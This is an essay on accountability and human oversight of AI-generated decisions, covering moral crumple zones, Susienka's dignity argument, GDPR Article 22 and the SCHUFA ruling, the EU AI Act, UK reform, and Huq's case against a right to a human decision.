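Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what control requires when a machine comes between a person and the result. They wrote mainly about weapons, over which governments and campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it in detail. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on could also be described as in the loop. They set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

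The "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did. For example, image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An office can fail in a similar way. Suppose a benefits office generates letters that threaten to stop payments when a form is late, and a flood has just halted the post. The staff would not want to threaten anyone that week. If the letters still go out unchanged, the system no longer tracks the staff's reasons, even though every sentence in the letters is accurate. A reviewer could fix this by deleting the threat from each letter, or a manager could change the instructions once.

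The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. That person need not be the operator. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. By the same reasoning, a hospital director who buys an AI scribe without testing it may be responsible for an error in a note she never saw.

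Institutions can also trace responsibility to the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automation and their press coverage. Her term describes holding someone responsible who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

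*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier technological disasters, quotes Elish on an air accident. Certification covered the autopilot but not how the pilot and autopilot worked together. Because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way the certification process recognised, only the pilot could be found at fault. The paper predicts the same in medicine, where a chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to be the human in the loop.

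Whether it is unfair to blame the nurse depends on her working conditions. If she has one minute to approve each answer and cannot open the patients' records, she has no way to discover an allergy. The hospital sets the pace and withholds the records, so it deserves most of the blame. If she has the record and ten minutes but approves the answer without reading it, it is fair to blame her. Most lawyers whom courts have sanctioned for citing invented cases also could have checked, because looking up a case takes minutes.

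A crumple zone also undermines efforts to prevent errors, because a hospital that can blame a nurse for each failure has less reason to fix the chatbot or slow the pace of work.

### Reviewer, signatory or liable institution

Generative AI cannot be held accountable for its outputs. *The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) argues that it has no consciousness or intentions, so praising or blaming it makes no moral sense. An institution can instead hold the person who checked or signed the item responsible, or take responsibility itself.

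The best case for requiring a human reviewer is that someone should be able to explain the output to the people it affects. Suppose a patient finds a line in her record saying that she refused treatment, and she asks her doctor why it is there. If the doctor read the note before signing it, she can say what she remembers of the conversation and why she kept the wording. Otherwise she can say only that the software wrote it, and asking the software for its reasons just produces more generated text. Having a second AI system check the note does not remove the need for a human reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that because a person is accountable, somebody must verify the second system's work too, and so on until the chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited. The case for review is strong for medical notes, police reports and other documents that make claims about a particular person.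 It is weaker for a notice about library opening hours, since hardly anyone will ask for the reasoning behind it.

A signatory may be able to answer for an item without having read it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a research leader whose AI agent deals with dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the agent's purpose, so she writes down its aims, limits and priorities, says when it must refer a message to her, inspects what it has done, and revises her instructions. One day it exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen.

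The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she is not answerable, because she had no opportunity in that situation to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues reply that she is answerable because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. They call her answerability "strict", meaning that it holds even if she did nothing wrong. She owes an account to the people whose interests her role required her to protect, such as the colleague whose draft it was. If she can justify or excuse what happened, she is not to blame. The company that supplied the agent may also have to answer, in which case both are fully answerable, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

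Under this argument, people don't need to approve every item, but they must still properly inspect the work afterwards. Baum and colleagues warn that written rules and regular reviews can turn into "oversight theatre". The argument also depends on the research leader's power over the agent's instructions. A press officer who signs leaflets because it is her turn, under rules that someone else wrote, has not had the same chance to take precautions.

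The remaining option is to make the institution liable, whoever read or signed the item. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, is easier to apply here than criminal responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that it requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on the language people use about AI agents, recommends strict liability so that firms cannot escape responsibility by pointing to an agent's autonomy. This is a policy proposal, and current law varies by country.

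It makes sense to hold the institution liable because it chose the system, set the workload and can afford to pay or insure. Liability also corrects the clinic's calculation, because if the clinic has to compensate patients in full, its loss from an error rises from 50 to 200 and the check it had dropped becomes worthwhile again. However, a hospital can settle every claim without telling anyone why the note was wrong. Baum and colleagues treat compensation separately from answerability. Their account identifies whom people can bring claims against, but it does not settle who must pay or how.

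The patient with the false line in her record might want to know why her doctor accepted that sentence, why the hospital thought the scribe was safe to use, or who will pay for the operation she missed. A reviewer can answer the first question, a signatory who helped set the rules can answer the second, and a liable institution can settle the third. To keep someone answerable, an institution therefore needs a person to read each item only where people can reasonably ask for the reasons behind a particular sentence. Elsewhere, a signatory with real authority and an institution that pays may be enough. Someone who signs without having read the item or had any say in how the office produced it can't answer any of the patient's questions, but the hospital can still blame them.

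## Respect for human dignity

Suppose a court's AI system recommends four years in prison for a man convicted of robbery, and every experienced judge who looks at the case agrees. The recommendation contains no error, and a named official will answer questions about it. If the man still has a claim to a human judge, the reason can't be to prevent errors or keep someone answerable. Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that the reason is his dignity.

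### Susienka's argument

Susienka is concerned with high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She sets aside weapons and self-driving cars, where nobody may have time to take over. Her argument about the person on the receiving end has five steps:

1. A judge or doctor owes recognition respect to the person she decides about.
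2. When the decision could change that person's life, respect requires someone to endorse the judgment for this person, aware of what it will mean for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. An official who merely passes on the system's output has not done it either.
5. So nobody has shown the person the respect they have a right to, even if the output is correct.

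The term "recognition respect" comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect*. He contrasted it with appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's character or achievements. A judge may have no esteem for a man who robbed a pensioner, but she still owes him recognition respect, which means giving proper weight in her deliberation to the fact that he is a person. Because this respect lies in how someone deliberates, no one can tell from the result whether it was given. Two judges could pass the same four-year sentence, one after considering the man's age and the children he supports, the other after glancing at the name of the offence.

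Endorsing a judgment takes more than announcing it. A doctor who says "the system recommends stopping treatment" has only reported a recommendation. She endorses it when she is prepared to say "I think we should stop", knowing that the patient had hoped to attend her daughter's wedding in June. Susienka adds that the decision-maker should feel something when making such a decision. This is more convincing as a demand for understanding than for distress, since a calm judge may respect a defendant as much as an upset judge does.

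Susienka accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness and emotions and are not vulnerable as people are. A judge, for example, has some idea of what prison means because she could be imprisoned too. Philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever be conscious, but Susienka also argues that even a system capable of moral responsibility would lack the obligations that human beings have to one another. It is therefore doubtful that people should give it that responsibility.

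She also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, but her claim that probability is no guide to an individual case goes too far. A doctor who recommends a drug because it helps 70% of similar patients is relying on statistics about others, and ignoring them would make her a worse doctor. The doctor can also learn that this patient is a pianist who fears losing the feeling in her fingers more than a relapse. An AI system could use that information too if somebody typed it in, so the objection adds little to the claim that no machine can take responsibility for the choice.

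Susienka distinguishes her concern from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a bad result. The loss she describes occurs even when the result is good and everyone knows which official is in charge.

### The people who hand decisions over

Susienka also argues that judges and others who regularly leave serious decisions to AI lose practice in making them, and may stop feeling that they have any part in shaping their society. She takes the phrase "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that democracies break down when people feel shut out and think their contribution doesn't matter.

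Susienka thinks that people who keep making sentencing decisions also keep thinking about which punishments are compatible with human dignity. For example, a judge who has to send a 19-year-old to prison under a mandatory sentencing law must consider whether the law is good, and she may say in her judgment that it isn't. An AI system could apply the same law correctly ten thousand times without anyone having to consider whether it is good.

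She offers no measurements of judges or doctors to support this prediction. The opposite could happen if AI took over judges' routine paperwork and left them more time for hearings. The prediction is most plausible where a whole profession stops making a kind of decision and stops training people to make it.

Susienka doesn't want to prevent people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, perhaps because their country's courts have long treated people like them unfairly. A defendant who asked for an AI judge has less reason to complain that the court disrespected him, but his consent doesn't affect the argument that human judges lose practice.

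### Why the power to override may not be enough

Susienka doubts that letting a person override a system's proposed decisions protects the people affected, because reviewers feel pressure to go along with the output. An institution that bought the system to save time also loses that saving if they reopen every case. She quotes a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, who warns that such reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Susienka's own example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its makers did not intend it to be used alone, but she says it frequently has been.

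These are reasons to expect the compromise to fail in practice, and Susienka accepts that over-reliance is not a conceptual problem. A reviewer who really makes the decision could therefore satisfy her. The number of overrides is poor evidence of this, because a doctor who agrees with the system a hundred times in a row may have thought hard about every patient, and one who often disagrees may simply dislike the software. Better evidence would be that the doctor had time to read the file, heard from the patient, and can explain the decision to the patient as her own.

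Reviewing for dignity also requires attention to each person affected, while reviewing for errors can rely on a sample. An office can estimate its error rate by checking a random tenth of its letters, but if the letters contain life-changing decisions, nobody has considered the cases of the other nine in ten people. A more accurate model doesn't solve this, because the objection is to the lack of human consideration rather than to errors.

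### Kant and the image of God

Susienka notes that the source of dignity is contested, but her argument doesn't depend on settling the question. The best-known secular account is Immanuel Kant's. *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* (Hanna and Kazim, 2021) opens with his distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price, such as a hospital bed, can be replaced by an equivalent, but a human being can't, because human beings are capable of morality. Kant called this irreplaceable worth dignity. In Hanna and Kazim's version, the basic duty is never to treat a person merely as a means or as a thing. The word "merely" matters because a patient uses her doctor as a means of getting well and can still treat him as a person.

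Hanna and Kazim say that singling a person out only as an example of a type reduces that person to a thing. Susienka similarly objects that AI systems treat people as "kinds". To refute anyone who denies that dignity exists, Hanna and Kazim ask whether he could rationally agree to be beheaded merely because of his skin colour or religion. They argue that any sincere reason for refusing amounts to an appeal to his own dignity. But he might refuse because he wants to go on living, which he can want without believing in dignity. Their argument shows at most that few people would give up the protection that dignity is supposed to provide them.

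Christian accounts find the source of dignity in God. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two of its departments, treats intelligence as an essential part of how God created human beings in his image. *AI* (Tornielli, 2025), a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, explains the note's view that AI performs tasks but cannot think or replicate moral discernment. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that puts the equal dignity of all human beings among the foundations of the Church's social teaching. Catholic Outlook's commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, points out that the encyclical has more authority than the earlier note. Susienka's argument assumes less than the Vatican's position, because it holds even if a machine thinks in some sense, so long as the machine can't take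 responsibility.

The two traditions can disagree about who has dignity. Hanna and Kazim tie dignity to mental capacities that depend on a living body, and accept that a human being who has permanently lost the biological basis for those capacities no longer has dignity. If an AI system recommends ending life support for a patient who will never regain consciousness, a doctor might, on their account, owe recognition respect only to the patient's family, whereas a Christian would say that the doctor also owes it to the patient. A hospital can require a doctor to consider the case without resolving this dispute, because the family has to live with the decision whichever view is right.

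### Objections

A patient wrongly refused treatment may die, and it is little comfort that a doctor considered his case first. If an AI system wrongly refuses two patients in every hundred and doctors working alone wrongly refuse six, relying on the doctors alone wrongly denies treatment to four more patients in every hundred, whose dignity also matters.

Hanna and Kazim say it is twice as good to save two people as one, but they also describe the value of a person as an infinite number, higher than any price. These claims are inconsistent, because twice an infinite number of the kind they have in mind is the same number, which would make two deaths no worse than one. With an infinite value, the formula for deciding when a check is worthwhile would also approve any check that had even a slight chance of protecting someone's dignity, however many resources it required, so it couldn't help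 an institution choose where to put its reviewers.

Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and asks institutions to be honest about what they are giving up. She could also reply that a hospital rarely has to choose between the system and the doctor. The doctor can treat the recommendation as strong evidence, like a blood test result, and then decide for this patient. Some errors will return when the doctor wrongly overrules the system. If there are many, the hospital is sacrificing lives for respect, and most patients would probably prefer the lower error rate.

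Another objection is that human officials often give people very little attention. A magistrate with forty cases before lunch may hardly look up from the file. If she shows the defendant no recognition respect, he seems to lose nothing when a machine replaces her. Susienka can agree that the magistrate wrongs him, since Susienka objects to anyone turning such moments into merely bureaucratic affairs. But she can add that a magistrate is at least capable of listening, and that something the defendant says may get the magistrate's attention. That possibility is worth keeping, but it doesn't help a defendant whose magistrate has no time to hear him. If a court allows its magistrates three minutes a case, it can't claim that respect for defendants is its reason for using human magistrates.

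Susienka considers the objection that equal treatment by a machine is itself a form of respect, and that a system applying the same standards to everyone might look better than a judge who is lenient with young men who remind her of her son. She grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine is unbiased, but replies that equal treatment is not enough for recognition, because nobody has seen the defendant as an equal in a vulnerable position. Her reply works for a prison sentence, where personal circumstances matter a great deal, but is weak for a fixed parking fine, where they hardly matter.

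Discrimination is also a failure of recognition respect, and a defendant who expects it from human judges may care more about avoiding it than about having a judge's attention. A machine may not help him, though, if it also discriminates. According to Susienka, COMPAS wrongly marked Black people more often than white people as likely to reoffend, although the company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms.

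Finally, dignity may be too vague to guide policy. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, regard it as morally fundamental but also call it a "shibboleth", an idea with great moral force and no clear content. Hanna and Kazim complain that many legal documents and sets of AI principles appeal to dignity, but none they know of explains it adequately. Susienka prefers a broad conception of dignity and leaves it to public debate to settle which decisions need a human being, an approach that does not make the idea easier to apply.

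A hospital rule that staff must "respect dignity when using AI" gives a doctor no specific action to take. If the rule instead requires her to read the file, reach her own view and speak to the patient herself, she can follow it, and a manager can check whether she did.

### Which generated items need this attention

Susienka expects that the decisions most in need of protection from automation will be about liberty, health and relationships. Much generated content isn't used to make decisions about people, so an institution that accepts her argument still has to work out which of its uses of generative AI the argument applies to.

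A sentencing judgment is a clear case, but the AI system's contribution matters. If the judge hears the case, decides on four years and has the system organize her notes, she has already borne the weight of the decision. She then has to check that the text gives her reasons and no others. If the system proposes both the sentence and the reasons, she reads a persuasive case for four years before she has considered a different sentence. She can reduce its influence by writing down her own sentence and main reasons before she opens the draft, much as the editor of the blood pressure leaflet lists the necessary warnings first.

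Susienka says that a person denied cover for life-saving treatment deserves to have someone who appreciates the stakes both make the decision and communicate it. A careful decision followed by an automatic letter meets only part of this requirement. A doctor can still use AI to turn "does not satisfy criterion 4(b)" into plain English, provided that she reads the letter as the patient will and is available to talk about it. An insurance clerk who has never met the patient has weaker duties to her than her doctor does, but the patient has just as much to lose. The argument also counts against the form letters insurers sent long before generative AI, if nobody considered the patient. It has little force against a letter that refuses one brand of tablet but offers an identical one.

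A condolence message involves no decision, so Susienka's argument does not strictly cover it, but people can still find a generated one disrespectful. In February 2023, days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about looking after one another. The email ended with a note that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students objected, and the office apologised. The staff may have read and meant every word, and a reviewer looking for errors would have found little to correct.

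The students' reaction makes sense if such a message is meant to show that somebody has stopped to think about people who are grieving. Printed sympathy cards don't usually offend anyone, because everybody knows that the sender didn't write the verse but did choose and sign the card. Similarly, a dean who has thought about what to say could reasonably ask an AI system to tidy his sentences. Approving a message that the system composed without his input is a poor substitute, because he has skipped the thinking that the message was supposed to express. He also owes more to the parents of a student who has died than to the thousands of people who receive a general email.

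Human dignity is least at stake in a stock picture, such as the generated nurse on the health department's library poster. A designer still has to check the blood pressure cuff and the caption, but she wrongs nobody by approving the nurse without considering human dignity, unless the nurse has a real person's face.

### People shown in generated media

Someone who puts a real nurse's face in an invented scene uses her appearance as material, even though he makes no decision about her. Unless she agreed, he treats her merely as a means in Kant's sense.

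In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, Leo XIV (2026) calls faces and voices sacred because God gave them to us and they reveal each person's unrepeatable identity. He notes that the ancient Greeks used their word for "face" to define the person, and that the Latin word for "person" evokes the sound of a voice. He warns of deepfakes that violate people's privacy and intimacy, and asks media companies to clearly label generated or manipulated content.

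Marking content as AI-generated protects viewers better than it protects the person shown. A woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her gains very little from a label saying AI made it. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced image and video editing features for Grok, his company's chatbot, and a scandal followed over users "undressing" people in pictures. Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues for a "right not to be generated". Without exceptions, this right would also forbid an AI-generated cartoon of a prime minister, so it would need to depend on what the image shows as well as whether the person consented.

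The legal scholar Anna Su thinks that existing vocabulary cannot fully express the challenges of generative AI, and in *A Right to Reality* (2025) she uses dignity to identify the human interests at stake. Her title suggests an interest that viewers share with the people depicted. A fake video of a mayor admitting to fraud harms the mayor, but it also harms a resident who votes because of it or who later refuses to believe a genuine recording. Identifying these interests gives a picture editor a reason to think about people who are not in the picture, though it doesn't tell her which images to reject.

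An editor's care cannot replace the consent of the person in the picture. When members of the public use an image generator directly, no editor is involved before the image is made, so the company that runs the generator has to prevent abusive requests from producing images.

### Authors and performers

In his January message, Leo XIV also objects to the use of great works of music, art and literature as mere training material for machines. He fears that generated media will turn audiences into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts", and asks that the authorship of journalists and other creators be protected. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, he recalls John Paul II's teaching that people use their freedom and creativity through work, and that fair wages show whether a worker is treated as a person or merely as a cost. Leo XIV concludes that automation should not be judged by efficiency alone.

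Kant's distinction between price and dignity helps to separate the performer from the performance. He held that whatever pleases our taste has an "affective price", so even a much-loved recording can in principle have an equivalent, but the singer has dignity and therefore has no equivalent. If listeners enjoy a synthetic voice as much as hers, a radio station may have less reason to buy her recording, but it has just as much reason to ask her before imitating her.

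Payment does not remove the need for a person's approval either. Suppose the well-known singer in the health department's jingle had licensed an artificial version of her voice for public information and the agency had paid her properly. The department's editor can catch the false medical claim in the chorus, but she can't know everything the singer would refuse to say. The singer might gladly promote blood pressure checks but refuse to mention the drug company that sponsors them. The agency should play her the finished jingle and let her refuse it, even if the department has already approved every word.

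## The right to a human decision

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to summarise claimants' files and draft its decision letters. A woman with a damaged spine applies for a disability payment, and the summary of her file wrongly lists two medical assessments as missed. A caseworker with ninety files to get through reads the summary, then signs and sends the refusal. Even if the office has a low error rate and a manager who answers for the system, she wants a person with the power to change the decision to look at her case. Many legal systems give her some claim to this, but they differ on what it includes, and legal scholars disagree about whether it should exist.

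### From a French law to Article 22

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) traces the right to a 1978 French law on data files and civil liberties. The law barred judges from basing a decision about someone's conduct on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality, and a second clause dealt with administrative decisions. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive required member states to create a right against significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated a person. The word "solely" made this weaker than the rule for French judges, because an institution could still use an automated profile if a person also took part in the decision. Huq found little sign that either law changed much in practice. He mentions one German ruling, which placed credit scoring outside the directive's scope.

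The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. It binds companies and most public bodies directly, with fines that can run into millions of euros. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit.

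Article 22 has three exceptions. An institution may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as the benefit claimant's medical history.

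Meg Leta Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, explains why Europe has a right to a human decision and the United States has no general equivalent. European lawmakers saw automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the person whose data was processed, since a claimant could be judged without anyone listening to her. American policy promoted full automation as a way to make decisions fair and objective, since a human clerk could be biased against a claimant because of her accent.

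The contrast is incomplete. Huq found little evidence of what motivated the 1995 provision, so dignity may explain the European tradition better than it explains that text. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk score but held that it could not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

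*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that political entities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right. The paper distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide, and a right to exclude machines entirely from some kinds of decision. A benefits office would need different arrangements for each.

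If claimants can contest decisions, nobody has to read every letter before it goes out. The office needs a reviewer who can open the full file, hear the woman's account of the two assessments and overturn the refusal. It also has to tell claimants that they can ask for a review, since someone who assumes the letter is final won't request one.

If claimants can opt out of automated decisions, the office must keep enough staff to decide cases without the system. A caseworker who reads only the generated summary hasn't given a claimant the human decision she asked for. The right is also of little use if a human decision takes eight months and an automated one takes a day. In 2022, the White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed letting people opt out of automated systems, but only "where appropriate".

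Banning machine decisions protects people who don't know they could ask for a human one. But it also prevents a claimant from choosing a machine when she has good reason to distrust the local officials.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it. The right to contest such decisions therefore applies mainly where an exception allows them. Huq, writing before the ruling, read the article as an opt-out, which its wording suggests.

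### When a draft counts as a decision

The benefits office might reply that its AI system decides nothing, because a caseworker signs every letter. The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument in the case that produced that ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*.

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that its clients made the actual decisions.

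Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring to the woman because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it because a bank generally doesn't have the information.

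That ruling concerned a number, so lawyers have to argue by analogy when a system produces prose. The analogy is weak if a caseworker decides the claim and then has AI turn her reasons into a letter. It is strong if AI writes a summary of the claim that ends with "criteria not met, refuse" and caseworkers nearly always follow that recommendation, especially if an outside company supplies the summaries and won't explain how its system works.

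A summary without a recommendation is the hardest case. The line about the missed assessments contains no recommendation, but if the office refuses everyone who misses two, the claim will be refused because of that line. The SCHUFA reasoning would seem to apply, since the Court looked at the role the score played in the outcome rather than at what SCHUFA called it. Taken too far, this reasoning would make any generated document in a file a decision. Courts could avoid that by asking whether the document evaluates the person and whether the result nearly always depends on it.

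When an office runs its own system, whether Article 22 applies depends largely on what the caseworker does. Huq cites guidance from the EU's data protection working party that a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person reviews it and considers other factors. A caseworker who has seen only the summary doesn't meet that condition, because they have no other factors to consider.

The office should keep a record of what its caseworkers consulted. If they agree with the system in 98% of cases and no such record exists, a court could infer that the system makes the decisions.

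### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

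A developer could satisfy much of this for the benefits office by linking each sentence of the summary to its source document. The caseworker could then click on "missed two assessments" and see that no record supports it. A separate article would require the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The high-risk list covers uses rather than types of software. It includes AI systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and systems used in recruitment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. A text generator that only writes press releases is not on the list, although the labelling duties in Article 50 may apply. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, such as translating documents for a file, or that improve text a person has already written. A supplier might claim this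 exemption for a system that summarises files, but it isn't available if the system profiles people, for example by evaluating their health or reliability.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that on 13 May 2026 member states' representatives confirmed a deal to amend the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date covers listed uses such as benefits, and the second covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even when Article 14 applies, it will not entitle the claimant to demand a human decision, so she will still have to rely on Article 22.

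### Reform in the EU and the UK

The European Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a separate bill to amend the GDPR, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Under the proposal, an institution could automate a decision that met the conditions of Article 22 even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move the law away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

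The member states seem to have been wary of the change. The presidency of the Council, where they negotiate, circulated a compromise draft on 20 February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. The draft is only a negotiating position, and the existing article applies until the Council and Parliament adopt a new one.

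The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules apply only to decisions made since 5 February 2026. For most personal data, an institution may now let a machine make a significant decision alone, but it must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

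The old approach survives for health data and other sensitive categories. A UK office could fully automate the woman's disability claim only with her explicit consent, or if the law required or authorised it for reasons of substantial public interest. (A contract can take the place of legal authority, but a benefit claimant doesn't usually have one.)

Under the UK act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a caseworker signed ninety letters without reading them, the decisions would not be entirely automated under the intelligence services' definition, because she could have rejected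 any of them, but her involvement would hardly be meaningful. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on guidance about the new rules.

### Huq's case against the right

Huq doubts that any of these laws has a sound justification. He points out that people design, train and maintain every machine-learning system, so a right to some human involvement would be trivial to satisfy. The right therefore has to mean human judgment after the system has classified a particular person. He considers state decisions about giving out benefits or using coercion, where the decisions are numerous and there is enough past data to make predictions. He examines four possible grounds for the right.

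He thinks machines are generally more accurate than people at tasks either could do. He cites a study of domestic violence defendants in which decisions based on machine forecasts could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He acknowledges that critics question whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. He also accepts that errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but human decision-makers have the same problem.

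Huq next considers a person's interest in taking part in the decision and giving reasons. Some people want to take part even if it changes nothing. Huq replies that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine your failings in a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to you, so an impersonal system may be less humiliating. He suspects that the wish for human contact is a habit that our children won't share. Huq may be right about some people, but if claimants differ in what they find humiliating, it makes sense to let each of them choose between a human and an automated decision.

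Giving reasons can also correct mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official looked into it. But he argues that a right of appeal also attracts people whom the system correctly refused, and that people with money or education are more likely to use it. Reviewers also add errors. In studies of probation officers, predictions were less accurate overall when officers overrode a risk assessment tool.

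Appeals can increase the number of wrong decisions. In an invented example, an office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 people, 25 appeal, and so do 150 of the 950 who were rightly refused. If the reviewer gets 80% of appeals right, she grants the payment to 20 people who are entitled to it and 30 who aren't, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 60. But a wrongful refusal can do more harm than a wrongful grant. It may leave a disabled woman unable to pay her rent, while a wrongful grant takes one payment from public funds. If a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant, the appeals do more good than harm.

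Huq's later essay in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, describes a case that partly counts against his position. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of these accusations were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44% were false, which Huq observes is little better than tossing a coin. The two groups of claims may have differed, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the officials helped. Still, it suggests that human review can prevent many false accusations when the system is very bad, and the people affected can't wait for a better one.

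Individual treatment is the ground for this right that sounds most like the argument from dignity. One version is that the state owes people reasons for its decisions. Huq answers that officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street, and that a system's designers have already built their reasons into it. Another version, which Susienka also holds, is that a person deserves to be judged on her own conduct rather than on statistics about others. Huq replies that machines can also use facts about the individual.

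Huq concedes that the difference between statistical evidence and direct observation can matter when the state holds someone responsible for a past act. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on that basis that the screen is blue now, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. Only the friend would have noticed if the screen had been another colour. Huq's reason for the concession is that punishment deters people only if it depends on what they actually did. He thinks the difference rarely affects the systems he has in mind, since most of them predict the future.

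The last ground Huq considers for the right is its wider social effects. Requiring a person to decide slows down a state that could otherwise use its powers with little effort, and might guard against automation bias. Human decisions also allow legal rules to develop, and the right might restrain governments and companies that gain power from their data. Huq is sympathetic but doubts that individuals deciding separately whether to complain can achieve any of this. He would prefer audits, or measures that directly break up concentrations of power.

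He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of performance in its field. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. In the Psyche essay, he suggests that auditors or an ombudsman should enforce this right. The complaint would be that the system fails systematically, not that it got one claimant's case wrong, so fixing the system would also help people who never complained.

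### From predictions to generated text

Huq was writing about systems that predict and classify, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, but his point about who appeals applies equally to generated letters. A confident claimant with a lawyer in the family is more likely to contest a false summary than someone who struggles to read it.

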